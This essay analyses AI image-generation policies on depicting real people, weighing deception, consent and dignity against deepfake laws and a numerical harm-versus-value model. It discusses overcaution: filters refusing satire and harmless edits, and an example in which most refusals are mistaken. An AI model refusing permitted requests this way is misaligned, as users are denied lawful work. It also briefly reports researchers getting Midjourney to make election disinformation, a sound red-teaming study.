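A campaign that OpenAI turns away can take the same leaflet to Anthropic, but two companies can disagree about campaigning without either being inconsistent. It is more serious when one company gives two answers to the same request, because its users can't follow both and its filter can apply only one.

### Which inconsistencies are real

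A company can have good reasons for treating two depictions differently. One may do far more damage than the other, a video may convince people more easily than a drawing, or the law may differ from place to place. The last column of the table shows which differences such reasons explain.

| Inconsistency | Example | Real contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| A label excuses satire but not sexual images | Anthropic exempts disclosed parody from its ban on impersonation, but no disclosure makes non-consensual intimate imagery acceptable. | No, severity explains it |
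| Consent matters for editing but not for generating | OpenAI's 2025 guidance required consent for editing a president's photograph, but let users generate a new one unless he opted out. | Yes for public figures, no for private people |
| Ridicule is both protected and forbidden | Anthropic exempts parody in one clause and bans humiliating individuals in another. | Yes, on a literal reading |
| One company bans campaigning and another bans only deceptive campaigning | OpenAI bars even truthful campaign messages at scale, while Anthropic bars false, misleading or disguised ones. | No, the companies have different aims |
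| Consent is both required and not required | Google's policy bans impersonation only when the user means to deceive, but Google's help page lists using someone's image without consent as misuse. | Yes |
| Video needed an opt-in and still images an opt-out | OpenAI tried to block public figures in Sora unless they enrolled, while its image generator could depict them until they objected. | Partly, because the medium explains some of it |
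| The same picture breaks a rule in one place and not in another | SpaceXSI bars violations of publicity rights, which vary from state to state. | No, the law explains it |

Anthropic's treatment of labels is reasonable, because a label stops readers from thinking that a senator wrote a spoof press release but does almost nothing to address the actor's complaint about the nude.

The US Senate drew the same distinction when it passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue in federal court. Under the bill, a realistic fake counts as an "intimate digital forgery" whatever label or context comes with it. The Take It Down Act leaves open whether words printed across a nude make it distinguishable from an authentic picture. The DEFIANCE Act would settle that question for lawsuits, but not for prosecutions. The image must still look real, so a nude clay figure of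 the actor would fall outside the bill.

Rules that treat editing a photo differently from generating an image protect a private person such as a schoolteacher, but they handle requests for a picture of a president inconsistently, depending on whether the user types his name or uploads his portrait. A company can avoid this inconsistency by basing its decision on the finished picture, which OpenAI's filters already inspect before the user sees it.

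Anthropic's rules leave unclear whether Claude may write a cruel, fictional secret diary of a senator. Anthropic could settle this by adding one sentence that extends the exemption to satire of public conduct. Midjourney bans offensive images of public figures outright, which is more consistent but much worse for satirists.

Google also addresses consent in a third document, the page where people report misuse of their likeness. There it invites complaints about pictures made without the person's "explicit consent" and says that making such pictures "may violate" its policy. The policy never states that rule in general terms, so Google should either add it or stop implying that it exists.

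OpenAI wrote that it made Sora's policies stricter than those for image generation because video was more realistic and added motion and sound. That is a fair reason to worry more about deception in videos, though it has weakened now that OpenAI warns that the realism of Images 2.5 could allow more convincing deepfakes. The reason never explained the difference in consent rules, because someone who hasn't agreed to appear in a video hasn't agreed to appear in a photograph either.

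### Four rules a company could adopt

A company that wanted one principle for all pictures of real people could refuse requests only for deception, or only for lack of consent and the indignity that often goes with it. It could also refuse only when both grounds apply, or whenever either does.

Free-expression groups come closest to supporting a deception-only rule. In *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*, the American free-speech group FIRE imagines a teacher who shows her class an AI video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy, then faces thousands of dollars in damages because the video looks too real. FIRE argues that creativity cannot thrive "under constant permission" and that the law can already punish fraud and defamation, whatever tool someone uses.

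Inserra (2026), in *NO FAKES, Real Censorship*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, makes a similar case against the bill. He notes that the 2026 version has an exception for educational institutions, which may make the teacher safer than FIRE feared. But he also reports that Senator Peter Welch told the Judiciary Committee the bill was needed to stop an AI advertisement attacking Becca Balint, a congresswoman from Welch's state. Welch's reason was that the advertisement "was not satire", but politicians are likely to say that about a good deal of real satire.

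A rule about deception restricts satirists, biographers and teachers only if they mislead someone. It still needs careful drafting, because good satire might both harm a candidate's reputation and change how people vote. *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (Calvert, 2026) describes a Hawaii law, challenged by The Babylon Bee, that made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive media that risked either effect.

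The larger problem is that a rule against deception alone permits a fake nude of a real person if it is labelled as fake. It also permits the "ex-bot", an example from the philosopher Paula Sweeney that Kozlovski (2025) uses in *Deepfakes and Beyond*. John builds a chatbot that imitates his former partner Abigail and carries on the relationship with it. He knows it is software, so nobody is deceived, but Sweeney thinks his treatment of Abigail is intuitively a form of harassment.

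FIRE's argument is about what governments may punish, and FIRE doesn't ask companies to permit such things. After the Grok scandal, it argued that the First Amendment protects most sexual content involving adults, but it also expected public pressure, reputational risk and possible lawsuits to push xAI into improving its safeguards. A company that refused pictures only when they were deceptive would therefore be more permissive than FIRE's argument requires.

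Performers' unions base their case on consent. SAG-AFTRA's *Support the NO FAKES Act*, an open letter to Congress, calls for everyone, including high school students and public figures, to control their own likeness and voice. *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* (Fuster, 2026) reports that the letter had more than 16,000 signatures by mid-June. In *The NO FAKES Act is urgent, carefully crafted and constitutionally sound* (Bennett, 2026), the union's general counsel argues that generative AI has exposed a structural gap in American law, which the bill would fill with the first federal intellectual property right in identity.

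The union also rejects OpenAI's old arrangement for public figures. "Opt-out isn't consent", its leaders said in a statement that TheWrap quotes, though they gave Sora credit for letting people enrol their own likeness. Requiring consent has a practical advantage for a company, because an actor knows better than OpenAI's staff which depictions would hurt her, and if she decides, nobody has to guess what an audience will believe.

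Victims' advocates add that a sexual fake can injure someone even if nobody believes it is real. *DEFIANCE Act of 2024*, a summary of an earlier version of the bill from Senator Durbin's office, stresses that victims have lost jobs and may suffer lasting depression or anxiety even though the imagery is fake. The findings in a U.S. Congress version of the bill describe victims losing "control over their likeness and identity". The actor could claim the same loss of control over a nude with a label across it.

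A rule that protects only consent and dignity can't stop the candidate who fakes a picture of his own crowd, because he consents to the picture and it doesn't demean him. The subject's consent also does little to protect the audience of an authorised replica. Kozlovski describes CarynAI, a chatbot that the influencer Caryn Marjorie commissioned to help with nearly 300,000 messages a day from fans. It became a paid service costing up to a dollar a minute. One user spent thousands of dollars and said it helped him manage post-traumatic stress disorder. Nobody had designed or licensed it for therapy, and Marjorie's consent couldn't make it safe for that use.

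Even under the NO FAKES Act, deception matters as well as consent. FIRE points out that the act's exceptions for documentary, historical and biographical works don't apply if the work gives a false impression that the person took part.

OpenAI's likeness clause is the main example of a conjunctive rule. The best argument for such a rule is that it saves refusals for cases that almost everyone condemns. Kozlovski retells a case in which scammers cloned the voices of an elderly couple, rang their son's home at night and said they were holding his mother at gunpoint. The son and his partner paid $750. Neither parent had agreed to have their voice used, and the call worked only because the victims believed it. Under a conjunctive rule, the user gets the benefit of the doubt when only one ground applies, which fits Joanne Jang's view that AI companies should be slow to decide what people may create.

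The problem is that a label then excuses the lack of consent, and consent excuses deceiving the public. OpenAI avoids the worst results by separately banning non-consensual intimate content and deceit, so in the most serious cases its policy as a whole treats either ground as enough for a ban. The clause that requires both grounds mainly affects milder cases, such as the bakery's labelled advertisement.

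Congress had a better reason to require both a lack of consent and a realistic image in the Take It Down Act, because a criminal law has to be narrower than a company's rules.

Of the writers discussed so far, Jennifer Rothman comes closest to treating either lack of consent or deception as enough, since she objects both to fakes that people never truly agreed to and to authorised fakes that mislead the public. SpaceXSI's policy is similar, because either undressing someone or deceptively impersonating them is enough to violate it. The danger is that two grounds for refusing will produce more refusals. If the lack of consent were always enough, the president could veto the cartoon of himself as a baby. Rothman avoids this by making allowances for political comment and creative work. A company could do something similar by weighing a picture's harm against its value.

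### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a company could put numbers on that comparison. Let *p* be the chance that people believe a picture is real, and *q* the chance that the person shown hasn't consented. Let *D* be the harm if people believe the picture, *C* the harm to the person if they haven't consented, and *V* the picture's value to the user and everyone else, with all three on the same arbitrary scale.

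Each rule compares an expected harm with the value of the picture:

- The deception-only rule refuses when *pD* is greater than *V*.
- The consent-and-dignity rule refuses when *qC* is greater than *V*.
- The conjunctive rule refuses when *pq*(*D* + *C*) is greater than *V*. It counts harm only when the picture is both believed and made without consent, and it treats the two chances as independent.
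- The either-ground rule refuses when *pD* + *qC* is greater than *V*.

All the numbers below are invented. They show how the rules behave and don't estimate real harms.

| Request | *p* | *q* | *D* | *C* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled nude of the actor | 0.05 | 0.95 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Candidate's own fake crowd | 0.8 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Cartoon of the president as a baby | 0.02 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 5 |

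For the nude, a 5% chance of a harm of 10 from deception counts as 0.5, and a 95% chance of a harm of 10 to the actor counts as 9.5.

| Request | Deception only | Consent and dignity only | Conjunctive | Either ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled nude (*V* = 1) | 0.5, permits | 9.5, refuses | 0.95, permits | 10, refuses |
| Own fake crowd (*V* = 2) | 8, refuses | 0, permits | 0, permits | 8, refuses |
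| Baby cartoon (*V* = 5) | 0.2, permits | 0.9, permits | 0.2, permits | 1.1, permits |

The conjunctive rule permits all three pictures. The deception-only rule fails to prohibit the nude, and the consent-and-dignity rule fails to prohibit the crowd. Only the either-ground rule prohibits the nude and the crowd while still permitting the cartoon.

The conjunctive rule only narrowly permits the nude, because the expected harm is 0.95 and the limit is 1. If the chance of someone believing the picture rose from 5% to 6%, the expected harm would be 1.14 and the rule would forbid it. Oddly, a bad label would then protect the actor better than a good one.

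The either-ground rule permits the cartoon only if *C* is below about 5.3. If the company gave the president's humiliation the same weight as the actor's, *C* would be 10, the total would rise to 9.2, and the filter would refuse the cartoon. The conjunctive rule would still permit it, with a total of 0.36, which is that rule's advantage over the others that count harm to the person.

Who sets *C* therefore matters a great deal. If the company raises it whenever a public figure complains, the most easily offended politicians will get the most protection. It would be better to fix *C* by type of picture, high for sexual images and low for mockery of someone's public conduct. That is easier than working out a complete account of dignity, and it keeps the reviewer's own outrage out of the calculation.

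*V* has the same weakness. A reviewer who found the cartoon unfunny might lower its value from 5 to 1, and the either-ground rule would then block it, since 1.1 is greater than 1. Chief Justice Rehnquist feared that jurors would punish parodies they disliked, and a filter could suppress them through a number that nobody outside the company sees. Political satire should therefore have a fixed value too, regardless of how funny it is.

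Adding the harms also makes the either-ground rule slightly stricter than its name suggests. Suppose a magazine wants a realistic picture of a restaurant critic queuing for a burger, to illustrate an article on food snobbery. If the expected deceptive harm is 3, the expected harm to the critic is 3 and the picture's value *V* is 4, neither harm alone is enough to refuse the request, but their sum of 6 is. Adding them seems right when the harms accumulate. A company that disagreed could compare each harm with *V* separately without changing its answers to the three requests in the table.

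### Matching the remedy to the ground

An AI can reduce these totals without refusing. A label or a drawn style lowers *p* and permission lowers *q*, so each remedy reduces only one kind of harm.

The company could draw the candidate's packed square as an obvious illustration. If that cut the chance of belief from 0.8 to 0.05, the expected harm would fall from 8 to 0.5, and the company could make the picture even if it were worth only half as much to him. Drawing the nude as an obvious cartoon might reduce *p* to zero, but it would not reduce the actor's 9.5. Her verified permission might reduce *q* to 0.01. The total for the labelled nude would then be 0.6, less than its value of 1, and the company would need another reason to refuse it, such as a ban on all pornography.

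Labels don't remove all the deceptive harm of a realistic accusation. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a specific warning removed a little over three fifths of a fake confession's effect. If an unlabelled fake of a candidate's arrest had an expected deceptive harm of 8, a label that worked equally well would leave about 3. A picture with a value of 1 or 2 would still fail the test, even without counting the harm to the candidate. A cartoon style would probably help more than a label, but it couldn't protect a named clerk whom it accused of shredding ballots.

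Sora used several remedies at once. OpenAI addressed deception by putting hidden marks on every video and, on many, a visible watermark with the creator's name. The watermark moved around the frame, which made it harder to crop out than one in a corner. The app's characters feature addressed consent, and its optional limits on embarrassing scenes addressed indignity.

Companies also need rules against undoing these remedies. SpaceXSI bars users from removing watermarks or embedded information about a picture's origin, and OpenAI's 2025 guidance barred users from hiding the use of AI. Neither rule binds other people who find the picture online.

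Labels weaken satire, and FIRE compared California's compulsory notice to making a comedian announce every joke in advance. FIRE also opposes laws that compel AI disclaimers in general. A company should ask for a label only when viewers would otherwise mistake the picture for a recording, and not when an absurd style already makes clear that it isn't one.

Complaints after the fact are a weak substitute for permission. People can tell Google that someone used its Gemini app to generate their likeness without consent, but they can't use that process to get the picture taken down. If they think the picture is illegal, they have to file a separate request elsewhere. That may be tolerable when the picture is innocuous, but a nude may do all its harm before the person depicted finds the right form.

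Automatic removal would create different mistakes. Inserra cites studies of copyright complaints in which between 5% and 70% of notices were false or improper. The range is so wide that the studies must have covered very different kinds of notice or counted errors differently. Even at a 5% error rate, automatic removal would take down many lawful pictures.

### What a model cannot know

The worked example assumes that the company knows *p* and *q*. In practice, the model receives only a prompt, perhaps an uploaded photograph, and whatever else the user chooses to provide.

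Consent is hard to see in any of these. A U.S. Congress text of the Take It Down Act defines consent as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization", free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation or coercion. If a man uploads his girlfriend's photograph and ticks a box, or even attaches a note with her signature, the model still can't verify whether he frightened her into signing or whether she has since changed her mind. Kozlovski similarly asks whether Marjorie could withdraw CarynAI once users had formed attachments to it.

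This uncertainty matters less for some pictures than for others. If the company thought there was an even chance that the actor herself was asking for the labelled nude, *q* would be 0.5 and the total would still be 5.5, far above the picture's value, so the company could refuse without accusing the user of lying. For a flattering birthday portrait of a friend, *C* is so small that a wrong guess about consent hardly matters, and the company can take the user's word.

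Later use is just as uncertain, but the model can base its answer on everyone likely to send the same request instead of guessing what one user intends. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a realistic picture of the candidate's arrest, and 950 show it to a friend while 50 post it as news. A filter that can't tell them apart has to give them all the same answer, and 50 convincing fakes is a lot in the week before an election. If 1,000 people ask for the baby cartoon, all of them could post it without much danger to anyone.

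### The cost of refusing wrongly

Harmless requests probably far outnumber harmful ones, so even an accurate filter can make many wrongful refusals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company receives a million requests for pictures of real people and 1% of them are harmful. Its filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. That is 9,500 harmful requests and 49,500 harmless ones, so about 84% of its refusals are mistakes.

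Whether that is acceptable depends on how valuable the wrongly blocked pictures are. If each harmful picture would have done 10 units of harm, the filter prevents 95,000 units. The loss is 49,500 units if the harmless pictures are beach photographs worth 1 each, but 247,500 if they are political cartoons worth 5 each. A company could therefore justify this filter for nudes but not for satire, even though it is equally accurate in both cases.

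OpenAI hasn't published the numbers needed for this calculation on its filters, because its tests left out ordinary requests. It could easily add a test with requests for birthday jokes, news illustrations and rude cartoons of ministers.

In 2024, Midjourney went from being too permissive to being too strict. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate got it to produce election disinformation in 65% of their attempts, including a picture of Donald Trump in a jail cell. The company tightened its restrictions a few weeks later, and *Midjourney quiets down politics* reports that it then refused GZERO Media's request for a picture of Trump and Joe Biden shaking hands. Such a picture might mislead somebody, but it is much less alarming than one of Trump in jail.

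Some refusals are insulting. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang recalls that OpenAI's model used to reject requests to make a person's eyes look more Asian or to make someone heavier, which implied that those features were offensive. She also mentions the phrase "invisible graveyards" for benefits that never appear because a company feared the worst case. She finds the phrase too morbid, but it describes a real bias toward refusal, because the victim of a fake nude may hire a lawyer or speak to a newspaper, while someone who is refused a cartoon rarely complains.

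Legal liability makes this bias stronger. According to Inserra, the NO FAKES Act would make platforms that fail to remove replicas liable for damages of $25,000 per work if they had acted in good faith, and up to $750,000 if they had not. He cites an industry group's estimate that about 1,300 uploads could cost one service more than $1 billion. The Act would also make companies liable for tools "primarily designed" to produce unauthorised replicas, though a general image model might not meet that description. Companies face no comparable penalty for refusing a lawful parody, so a cautious company will tend to refuse too much.

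The two errors also differ in how easy they are to correct. A refused user can reword the request, try another company or draw the image by hand, while the actor can't recall a nude that thousands of people have saved. This is a good reason to accept more wrongful refusals for sexual images than for anything else. It is a weaker reason for political satire, particularly if the main companies all adopt the same cautious rule, because an amateur satirist may then have no other way to make the image before the joke is out of date.

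Appeals don't help much with this. Google lets users appeal when it restricts their accounts, and OpenAI invites appeals against mistaken enforcement, but a satirist whose prompt has failed wants the picture that afternoon. Verifying people in advance would be more useful for those who regularly need such pictures. Anthropic already lets cybersecurity and life science users apply for adjusted safeguards through verification programmes. A similar programme for newsrooms would give a company better evidence of how an image will be used than any prompt can. A broadcaster that wanted to reconstruct a minister's bribery from the trial record could apply once instead of having to get each prompt past the filter. The programme wouldn't help amateurs, who would still depend on the ordinary filter to judge their cartoons correctly.
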